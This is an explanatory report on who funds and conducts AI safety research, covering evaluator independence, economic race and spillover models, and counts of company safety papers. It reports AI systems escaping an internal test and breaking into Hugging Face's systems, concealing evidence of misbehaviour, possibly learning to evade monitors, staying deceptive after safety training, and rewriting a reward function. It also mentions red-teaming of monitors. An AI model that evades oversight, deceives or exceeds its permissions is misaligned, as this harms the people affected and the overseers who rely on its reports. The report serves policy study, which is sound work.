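# Who should fund and conduct safety research at AI companies

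## What safety research and safety systems are, and who pays for and does the work

AI safety research is meant to find, measure or reduce the harm that AI systems could do. Much of it concerns the models of a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies are usually called frontier developers because they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models write text and computer code, and increasingly run as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision.

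Frontier developers study the dangers of their own models, set the budget for that research, and decide whether to release the models. Critics think this leads to too little safety work and lets commercial interests distort the work that is done. Defenders reply that nobody else could do the work as well. The dispute intensified in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic and OpenAI then agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises.

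### Finding out and acting on it

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which followed a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, sorts safety research into three areas. Risk assessment estimates how severe and likely a harm is. Development covers specifying, designing and checking a system so that it behaves as it should. Control means monitoring a system once it exists and intervening where needed. Researchers more often use narrower labels. Evaluation tests what a model can do and what it tends to do. Alignment tries to make a model's behaviour match what people intend, and interpretability examines a model's inner workings to explain that behaviour. Misuse prevention aims to stop people from using a model for harmful purposes such as hacking a company or building a bioweapon.

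Safety systems are the working arrangements around a model: monitoring, containment (limits on what the model can reach), incident response, rules for release decisions, and channels for staff complaints. Designing a better monitor is safety research, while running it every night and alerting someone when it detects a problem is part of a safety system.

Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of safety research. Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by the model and explained its reasoning, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an outside review in March 2026. OpenAI's monitoring of how its models are used inside the company is an example of a safety system. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it credited OpenAI with monitoring this internal use extensively. OpenAI shared incidents that the monitoring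 had found, including attempts to instruct another instance of a model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR cautioned that a later model that triggers fewer alarms may only have learned to evade the monitor, and that an outsider who tests a model just before release cannot tell whether this has happened.

Some safety research studies the safety systems themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking, or red-teaming, a subset of Anthropic's monitors for internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Finding them was research, but only Anthropic could fix them. This matters for funding because a grant to a university can pay for more research but cannot fix a monitor that runs on a developer's own servers.

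A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is one way to tie safety research to a release decision, since research supplies the evidence and whoever controls the release decides whether the argument is good enough.

### Who does the work

In-house teams are safety staff whom a developer employs and manages to study its own models. They do most of the testing that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 519 evaluations reported in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about new models, and puts the in-house share at 68%.

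An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices without being its employee. According to Business Standard, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded one such organisation, METR, in 2022, and it has had around 35 employees. Most outside testing has been done through an interface that the developer provides, so the evaluator can question the model but sees little of the company. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's offices and systems for a period. Proposals would give embedded evaluators "employee-like" access, which Charnock and colleagues define as access to systems, staff and unpublished information comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers.

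Some outside work consists of audits, which examine a developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria and end in a reported judgement, so a test score alone is not an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that the auditor needs deep and secure access. Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post by a staff member of the nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts, for example by attacking a monitor, from analysing evidence. A review of Anthropic's sabotage report analyses evidence that Anthropic mostly produced. Buck suspects that the two jobs need different skills, and that outsiders should generate only a small part of the relevant facts even when risks are highest. If he is right, much in-house work would remain under almost any reform.

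Universities and nonprofits research questions they choose themselves. An academic example is Stanford's HELM project, which *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists as an evaluation provider. This category overlaps with outside evaluation. METR, for example, tests particular models before release and also studies how the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has grown.

Governments also have institutes. The international network that links them, NAAIMES (2026), works on the science of measurement and evaluation. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. OpenAI lists the British and American institutes among its outside collaborators.

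### Where the money comes from

Companies fund their in-house teams from revenue, supplemented by investors' capital. Taxes fund the government institutes. Philanthropy supports much of the nonprofit work, and the sums have grown. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. Fees for service are the remaining source. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers every outside assessor direct payment, free use of its models or both, though some decline. OpenAI states that no payment depends on the result.

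Knowing who does safety work does not tell you who pays for it. A nonprofit may be funded by donations, fees, or both, and a developer can give money to a university. Some support is also not cash. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and, according to its donation page, declines gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided it with access and with tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage.

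Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and too small to fund the whole field, and proposes that the companies pay into a pooled fund. A body that no contributor controls would distribute the money.

### Five tests of independence

Almost everyone in the dispute favours "independent" evaluation, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. The word can refer to who pays for the evaluation, who employs the evaluator, who grants access, who controls publication, or who can act on a finding.

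A conflict of interest is any financial, career or personal tie that could bias an evaluator's or researcher's judgement. Payment is the most obvious source and gets the most attention, but employment can also create one. A researcher at a nonprofit that takes no company money may still hope for a job at an AI developer next year, or hold shares from a previous job at one.

Evaluators nearly always need the developer's permission to access a model. The METR site that hosts *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each model evaluation either "Partnership", as with the reports on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 onwards, or "No company involvement", as with a report on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Control over access can give developers more influence over evaluators than money does. A reader of Buck's post compared the evaluator's position to that of Arthur Andersen,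 the accounting firm that stayed quiet about Enron because the client was too valuable to lose. Buck conceded that the tension was concerning. Not every evaluator could survive losing its official relationships with developers, but he answered that Redwood could.

The contract between a developer and an assessor determines who controls publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing anything. A narrower arrangement gives the developer only a redaction right, which lets it have information removed from a report before publication. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, lets developers identify confidential business information but does not let them hide unfavourable results. Individual contracts may still override that rule. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers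 employee-level access*, citing a TechCrunch report, lists SecureBio among the evaluators that need Anthropic's permission to publish.

The power to act is what outsiders most often lack. Charnock and colleagues list where a serious finding could go: nowhere in particular, to a senior employee responsible for safety, to the board or another oversight body, or to a government. At OpenAI, a safety committee can delay a release. Zico Kolter, a committee member, testified that it had formally requested model delays twice, according to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026), which notes that details of when and why are missing.

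A hypothetical nonprofit, Larch, has thirty staff. Foundations pay all its costs, and its researchers answer to its own board. Two weeks before releasing a new model, a developer lets Larch query it but not see the training data or monitoring logs. Larch finds that the model hides its mistakes when nobody seems to be checking. The developer still releases the model, and Larch publishes the finding in full the same day, because the contract lets the developer remove only trade secrets.

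Larch passes the tests of payment, employment and publication. It fails on access, because the developer chose the model version and the dates and need not invite Larch again. It also fails on action, because its report could not delay the release. If the developer had paid Larch a fixed fee agreed in advance, Larch would have failed the payment test too, though its report might have been identical. If the developer had instead hired Larch's researchers, they would have seen the logs and perhaps had a voice in the release meeting, but they would have lost their separate employer and their right to publish. Moving an evaluator closer to the decision can make it less independent in other ways, and a single score for "independence" cannot show this tradeoff.

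### The claims in dispute

Critics of the present arrangement make three claims, and each can be true without the others.

Some critics claim that developers and everyone else together do too little safety work. Song and colleagues hold that investment in research must accelerate to keep pace with commercially driven growth in AI capabilities. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Such grades depend on what companies disclose. Buck recalls that Google scored poorly for security on a similar scorecard because it had said little about the subject, which led some Google DeepMind staff to find the scorecard less credible. "Too little" could mean too little compared with spending on new capabilities, or too little to bring the risk down to a tolerable level.

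They also claim that work under company control is skewed or ignored. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that developers largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results, and that companies "grade their own homework". The claim that research is skewed and the claim that it is ignored need separate evidence, because a company could choose flattering questions and act on every answer, or run honest research and release the model despite the findings.

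They also claim that other funders or other staff would do better. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that outside evaluators offer a diversity that company teams cannot match. But proof that company research is biased would not by itself show that others would do better, since an unbiased university team without the company's access might learn less. The claim also combines two reforms, since a pooled fund could change who pays for the research without changing who does it, whereas a public laboratory would bring in different researchers.

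The counterargument is that only insiders have the access and skill to do this work. For example, before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. It asked outsiders to review the method but not to repeat the experiments, because they needed infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". The reviewers' comments led to changes in the final procedure. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, likewise treats outside assessment as a complement to internal work. Even a Fortune (2026) article in favour of compulsory verification accepts that most of the expertise is inside the companies today.

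Lack of access is a different obstacle from lack of skill, though. Developers could grant access at any time, so its absence is weak evidence that outsiders are unfit for the work. Apollo Research (2026), another outside evaluator, warns that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control at all, and concludes that they should get it. Skill is harder to supply. Barnes has said that METR struggled to hire researchers because of a shortage of talent, not money, at a time when it advertised salaries of up to $503,000. This shortage supports the defenders' case, at least for the next few years. It also means that extra funding, from any source, may partly move the same few people between employers.

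### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can show why a company that bears the full cost of safety research but keeps only part of the benefit would fund too little of it. Establishing that a particular company does so also requires checking the models' assumptions about liability, reputation and competition.

Counts of papers, staff and money give a sense of the scale of safety work, but they don't measure its quality and they miss whatever stays private. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* acknowledges that its network includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so its 68% is a share of reported evaluations, not of all safety testing.

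Experiments and comparisons from older industries come closest to isolating the effect of who pays, because researchers can sometimes keep the task the same and change the payer. Whether the results apply to AI is a matter of judgement, since auditors of factory emissions work with settled measurements, while evaluators of AI still disagree about what their tests measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of the test.

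Company documents and employee testimony can reveal what managers knew and decided, but they come from people with something to defend or a grievance, and former staff who speak out are not a random sample. Investigations of incidents can trace a failure step by step, but they start from failures, so they cannot show how often the same safeguards worked. Outside investigators may also see only part of the record. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, METR and Redwood had six days on site and could not query the model involved.

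An evaluator agreement sets out what a developer has promised. Those promises are hardest to keep when the evaluator finds something damaging, and a contract signed in autumn 2026 has had little time to be tested that way. Financial disclosures show payments, grants and perhaps shareholdings, but not hopes of future employment or fears of losing access. Laws and public funds show which arrangements legislators think are workable. Evidence of their effects will take longer. Illinois, for example, has passed a law requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits starting in 2028.

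## Economic models: why a company may do too little safety research

A company pays the whole cost of its safety research, but many of the people the research protects are not its customers, staff or shareholders. Economists expect companies to underinvest when many of the benefits go to outsiders. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies this reasoning to AI because safety failures can hurt people who never used the product, and a company has less reason than society to prevent those losses. By this argument, even a company with careful, honest managers who knew the risks exactly would do too little safety research.

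### A loss that falls mostly on others

An invented example shows where the company would stop spending. Let x be its spending on safety research in billions of dollars, and let the probability of a disaster be 0.1·exp(−x/5). With no research the probability is 10%, and each additional $3.5bn (about) halves it. The disaster would cost L = $1,000bn in total. The company would bear a share a = 0.1 of that, or $100bn, through damages, lost customers and a lower share price.

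The company minimizes the sum of its spending and its own expected loss, x + aL·0.1·exp(−x/5), which here equals x + 10·exp(−x/5). The first dollar of research cuts the company's expected loss by $2. Later dollars cut it by less, because less risk remains, and the company stops when another dollar would save it exactly $1. This happens when the probability is down to 5%, after the company has spent 5·ln 2, or about $3.5bn. Society's loss is ten times larger, so the first dollar saves society $20, and more research saves society more than it costs until the probability reaches 0.5%, which takes 5·ln 20, or about $15bn.

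The answer depends heavily on a:

| Share of the loss the company bears | What the company spends | Probability of disaster that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | nothing | 10% |
| 10% | $3.5bn | 5% |
| 50% | $11.5bn | 1% |
| 100% | $15.0bn | 0.5% |

It also depends on whether research works. If halving the probability cost $70bn instead of $3.5bn, society would not want the research either.

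Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses realistic numbers to try to estimate the socially optimal level of spending. He starts from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. On his figures, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if the welfare of future generations is ignored. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) puts that at more than $310bn a year for the United States, and reports Jones's view that current spending is far below the right amount. His estimate covers society's total spending and doesn't address who should pay. It also depends on a guess about how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured for AI.

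### Customers, courts and reputation

Defenders of company research can accept all of this but argue that a is larger than critics think, most obviously because customers dislike models that fail. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents and will pay more for a safer model, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety even if the accidents never harm its own reputation. Competition also pushes the agencies to do more safety training of their own than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

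The provider may still do too little safety work, because it negotiates a fee with each agency separately and keeps only part of the gain that the work creates. The agencies would together pay for more, but they can't do so through separate negotiations. Tsoy limits the model to everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. That omission matters a lot in this dispute, because customers have the least interest in preventing harm to strangers. A business that buys a coding agent will complain if the agent deletes its files, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help somebody else build a weapon.

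A commenter in *ai arms race*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggested that developers need some safety to make a system effective in the real world. This is true for many failures and probably explains much of the safety work companies do. But this incentive doesn't protect against failures that stay hidden until after the sale.

Courts can make a company pay for harm to strangers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* treats product liability law and safety regulation as the usual correctives, which would move the company down the rows of the table above. But someone must first trace the harm to the company. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. It mentions the victims of AI-made intimate images as third parties who suffer such harms.

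Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A company worth $100bn can pay only a tenth of the damages from a $1,000bn disaster, so its a stays at 0.1 whatever a court orders. A company worth as much as the whole loss could pay in full, but no company would have to pay after a disaster large enough to stop courts and markets from working. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would raise the limit by putting insurers' capital at stake as well, but would not remove it.

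Reputational damage can affect a company faster than a lawsuit, but only if the public learns what went wrong. Nobody has a good estimate of the combined effect of these pressures. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found theoretical reasons to expect companies to underinvest in safety, but no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. The 2026 edition found that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there was limited evidence on whether these work in the long run.

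### Racing to be first

Even a company that would bear all the harm from a disaster might neglect safety because it fears that a rival will develop the technology first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

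A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team does not care who wins if e = 0, and sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team to overtake. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

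With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth the same (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so the second team has no reason to cut its safety. The leader's safety level of 0.4 still means a 60% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 would have allowed complete safety.

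More teams make a close race more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 73% with two teams and 87% with five. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

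The model covers precautions, such as a longer test before launch, but not research budgets. In the model, safety slows a team down but takes no money, and nothing one team learns helps another. If a foundation doubled the money for safety research, nothing in the model would change unless the research made precautions quicker to apply. But if a new testing method halved the time each precaution takes, the leader in the example could choose 0.8 instead of 0.4 and still keep its rival from overtaking. If the model is right, outside funders can help most by paying for safety that doesn't slow teams down.

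Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines the race and the spillover in one model. Three labs decide how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all three, and the labs also compete for a prize that favours whoever arrives first. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that period. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%.

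Gan attributes most of the gap in risk to the contest. Removing the contest before the spillover closes more than 90% of the gap, but the contest's share falls to 65% when Gan averages over both orders of removal. These figures are illustrative, because Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. Assuming a smaller share would have made the contest weaker.

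In Gan's model, requiring every lab to put 25% of its computing power into safety, up from 5% in the baseline, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54% if labs can still race as before. The drop is limited because Gan assumes that four times as much computing power makes safety learning only 1.5 times as fast. If safety research scaled better, the extra computing power would lower the risk further. Delay lowers the risk considerably in the baseline, though not under every set of assumptions, since a slower lab also spends longer exposed to dangerous models. Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it leaves each lab with as much to gain from speed as before.

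### When rivals hold back

Competing firms can sometimes avoid a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm can change how fast it develops capabilities at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

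The firms hold back if the risk is high enough, because neither wants to lose everything, and race if it is low. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. This is a serious reply to the simple race model, but these firms weigh only their own lost profits, so they could still race when the risk is much too large for everyone else.

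The two race models also have different implications for openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and adjusting. AI companies release models repeatedly and react to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to their situation. This is a reason to let outsiders see what a company has built but not yet released.

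Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain. They do not model who pays for that progress, so work by a university or public institute would help as much as work by the firms, provided the firms could use it.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race by choosing between Safe and Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a player one step. Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and paid more right away, but raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers preregistered a prediction that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between a maximum of 60% and one of 90%.

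In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and players who were ahead tended to choose it less. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). These results give the race models modest support. The failed prediction is a small reason to doubt that a higher personal stake makes competitors careful, though people playing a short game are a poor stand-in for a company with lawyers and a board.

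### An examiner who needs the client

Outside examiners could correct a company that does too little safety research or misreports what it finds, but they have a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them. Credit-rating agencies are the classic case, because the firms that issue bonds pay the agencies to rate them. After many top-rated mortgage securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) modeled this relationship in *The Credit Ratings Game*. In their model, the agency privately judges whether an investment is good or bad and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants that rating published.

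A rating agency that sees a bad investment weighs the fee for a good rating against the damage to its reputation if the investment fails. In a hypothetical AI version, an examiner earns $2m for a clean report and nothing for a damaging one. If a false clean report has a 10% chance of coming to light and would then cost the examiner $15m in future work, the expected penalty is $1.5m, so the examiner gains by filing it. At a 20% chance, the expected penalty is $3m and the examiner does better by reporting honestly. Reputation can therefore deter false reports, but only where failures come to light. Bond defaults are public, but a model that conceals its mistakes may never be caught, or may be caught years after the examiner has moved on to other clients.

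Bolton and colleagues show that the temptation grows with the client's importance to the examiner. They cite the US securities regulator's finding that 12 firms brought in 80% of the business in a sample of subprime mortgage deals. An examiner of frontier AI has even fewer potential clients. The temptation also grows in booms, when failures are rarer and more buyers take ratings at face value.

Even honest examiners can mislead the public if the client decides which reports to publish. Suppose two examiners each mistake a dangerous model for a safe one 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a developer with a dangerous model hires both, it has a 36% chance of getting at least one favourable report, which it can publish while withholding any unfavourable one. This is why Bolton and colleagues find that two competing credit rating agencies can serve investors worse than a single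 one. AI Frontiers raises the same objection to proposals to let AI developers choose among competing private certifiers.

In the model, an examiner who is paid in advance, whatever the verdict, has no reason to inflate a rating. The client can still shop around, so Bolton and colleagues would also require every rating that a client commissions to be published. They also warn that an examiner who gets the same fee regardless may put less effort into being accurate. OpenAI's stated policy of not tying payment to results addresses the fee, but an examiner may still be lenient in the hope of being invited to test the next model. Field experiments on auditors in other industries have tested how much these incentives matter in practice.

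The rating agency's problem arises because other people rely on its ratings. In-house research is less exposed to this problem than critics usually allow, because a company that studies its own model to decide what to do has good reason to want the truth, at least about the losses it would bear itself. Its incentive to shade the findings begins when it shows them to regulators, customers or the public. The theory therefore supports having outsiders check what companies publish more strongly than it supports moving all the research outside the companies.

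### Can the companies fix this themselves?

In the talk *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Jade Leung (2019), then a researcher on AI governance, argued that governments move slowly and lack technical staff, while companies see where the technology is heading and already operate across borders. Her argument relied on companies' self-interest rather than their kindness, since companies that ignore public concerns invite clumsy regulation and lose customers and staff, and they need a functioning world to sell into.

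Her best example comes from biotechnology. Companies that make DNA to order began screening orders for malicious uses before any rule required it, and the US government adopted the practice as policy a couple of years later. This shows that an industry can act before the government does, but it is an easy case, since screening orders does not force a company to give up a lead over its competitors.

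Leung wanted companies to lead but did not think they would be enough, and she said that monitoring compliance often needs a third party. When asked about companies whose values differ from the public's, she admitted that she had no solution for when they go the wrong way. Her talk was also more about rules and standards than research. It predates the government AI institutes, which have weakened her point about expertise. Her argument about speed holds up better, because a company can change its own monitoring in an afternoon.

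Companies can also solve the problem together by sharing research. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, near-miss reports, pooled computing power and shared alignment methods. Sharing methods spreads good techniques quickly and saves rivals from repeating work. But companies fear that competition authorities will object, and even an unfounded fear can stop them. An agreement to pause development is the most delicate case because it can look like an agreement to restrict output.

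Publishing safety research helps everyone but may not raise spending on it. Suppose that, in the invented disaster, three companies share the risk, each would lose $100bn, and each can use everything the others learn. Once one company has spent $3.5bn, none of them has reason to spend another dollar, so the total stays at $3.5bn, although $15bn would be best for society. Sharing prevents waste, since three secretive companies might each have spent that sum on the same discoveries, but it also lets each company wait for the others to pay. Felstead's pooled resources would help with this only if the companies also agreed on how much each puts in.

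### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some safety research also produces better products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. Tsoy counts this as a way to invest in safety because it can teach a model to avoid toxic replies and refuse to help with misconduct. The same technique makes a model much better at following instructions, which customers pay for.

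In the spillover argument, this by-product gives the company a reason to spend more on safety research. If every dollar of the research brought in 50 cents of extra revenue, the company in the example would spend 5·ln 4, or about $6.9bn, twice as much as before. Critics object that the research may also speed up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. If the by-product raised the initial probability of disaster from 10% to 20%, spending $6.9bn would reduce the risk only to 5%, the same level that $3.5bn achieved before, unless the company responded by spending still more. In a race like Gan's, the earlier arrival of these capabilities would also leave less time for safety knowledge to build up.

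It is unclear how often safety research speeds up AI development. Work on monitors or on measuring dangerous abilities seems less likely to do so than work on training methods, although a monitor that makes agents trustworthy also makes it profitable to run more of them. Outside researchers can also speed up development if they publish, because developers can read their papers. But companies profit from this side effect, so they have a reason to prefer projects that have it. A funder with nothing to sell can choose projects without it.

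### What to look for

None of these models can show that a particular company spends too little, because nobody knows L, a, or how much risk a billion dollars removes. But they do make testable predictions.

If spillovers matter, companies would be expected to focus their safety research on failures that their customers notice and neglect harms that fall on strangers or may never be traced to the company. Counts of papers by topic would show these gaps. Safety spending would also be expected to rise when a law makes companies pay for more of the harm. If a company spent heavily on unprofitable research into rare disasters without pressure from the law or the public, that would be evidence against the spillover account, or at least evidence that its managers care about more than profit.

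The race models predict that a company will test for less time when a rival is close behind or has just launched, and for longer when it is comfortably ahead. Internal records of planned and actual test periods would be better evidence of this than public statements. Fudenberg and Koh's model also predicts that companies will slow down together when they come to see the danger as severe and can observe each other's unreleased AI systems. If they stay at full speed under those conditions, self-interest restrains them less than the model implies.

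If depending on a client biases examiners, we would expect dependent examiners to report fewer serious problems than independent ones when both test the same model with the same access. We would also expect developers to drop examiners who embarrass them more often than those who praise them, and unpublished commissioned tests to have worse results than published ones. Only someone with a right to see both sets of tests could check the last prediction.

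## Counts of papers, people and money

If the spillover argument is right, companies will publish more on failures that customers notice than on harms to strangers. Outsiders can check this by counting and sorting papers, and two studies of the leading developers partly support it. Figures for staff and money are much rougher, and several are one person's estimate.

### Eighty papers from three companies

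In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They included technical research that makes an AI system less likely to cause a large-scale accident or to help someone do large-scale harm. They went through the companies' websites and searched a public archive for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers and put each under the one topic that fitted it best. The first version of the study left out some relevant papers because of a coding error, so the table uses the corrected numbers from September 2024. The last column summarises their view of what a company gains from each topic.

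| Topic | Papers | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: better ways to train models on people's judgements | 31 | More helpful products, soon |
| Interpretability | 19 | Easier hiring, and perhaps better model designs later |
| Robustness: reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Access to higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and the public |
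| Power-seeking: whether models try to gain resources or influence | 3 | Little, and it might limit what products can do |
| Honesty | 3 | A lot, if the techniques work |
| Safety by design: new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees | 2 | Little in the near term |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Help with privacy law |
| Model organisms: models that researchers give a flaw in order to study it | 1 | Little, and it might invite regulation |
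| Multi-agent safety: failures that arise when AI systems interact | 0 | Some, as agents spread |
| Control: keeping a model from doing harm even if it wants to | 0 | Use of models that the company doesn't fully trust |

Half of the papers concern human feedback or robustness, which customers would notice. A quarter concern interpretability, which fits the commercial explanation less well because its short-term payoff is weak. Customers hardly see it, and any improvement in products is indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that its popularity may owe more to Anthropic's history and values than to incentives that all companies share. They credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers. The corrected total is 19, so their figure may predate the correction, but Anthropic clearly wrote most of them.

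A topic with a high count may still need outside support. Companies have good reasons to work on safety evaluations, but they also have reasons to design tests that their models will pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to support evaluation research no matter how much of it companies do. They also warn funders not to choose projects based only on the counts, since a topic may have few papers because it is unpromising.

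### The forecast

Delaney and colleagues used the same analysis of incentives to predict that companies would continue to neglect model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design.

The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers study mice when experiments on people would be too difficult or risky. In one AI experiment, researchers trained models to be deceptive and found that the models generally stayed deceptive after safety training. Companies may worry about the publicity from such work. They may also worry about lawsuits, because a company that has demonstrated a danger in its own laboratory will find it harder to deny negligence after an accident.

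Companies have less reason to prevent multi-agent failures because, if several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be impossible to tell which company was responsible. Safety by design is long-term work with uncertain results, and it could require companies to abandon the methods behind their current products. Delaney and colleagues expected more company work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

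Their count stops in July 2024, so it can't show whether the forecast came true. A few prominent papers since then wouldn't settle it either, because the forecast concerns where companies put their effort overall. Delaney and colleagues also thought that Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered model organisms, might be an exception and continue this work against its incentives. More such papers from Anthropic alone would therefore be weak evidence against the forecast, while a steady flow of them from OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be strong evidence.

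Anyone who repeats the count should also widen the search. Google DeepMind had already published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents, but the search's rules on first authors, titles and company web pages excluded this and other multi-agent work. Assigning each paper to only one topic is also a problem, because some work fits more than one. Under the topic of power-seeking, Delaney and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, but they note that it overlaps with model organisms. With totals of one and zero, counting two or three papers differently would change the result.

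The prediction about control has some support from outside the literature, because the internal monitoring that METR reviewed at OpenAI and Anthropic is control in practice. That monitoring may never appear in a paper, so a count of publications could still show almost no control work by the companies.

Research that companies neglect may still be funded elsewhere. When Delaney and colleagues wrote, a British government agency had already committed £59 million to research on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, the most ambitious form of safety by design. A new funder might do more good by paying for research on model organisms, if the incentives against it are as strong as Delaney and colleagues think.

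### Research before and after release

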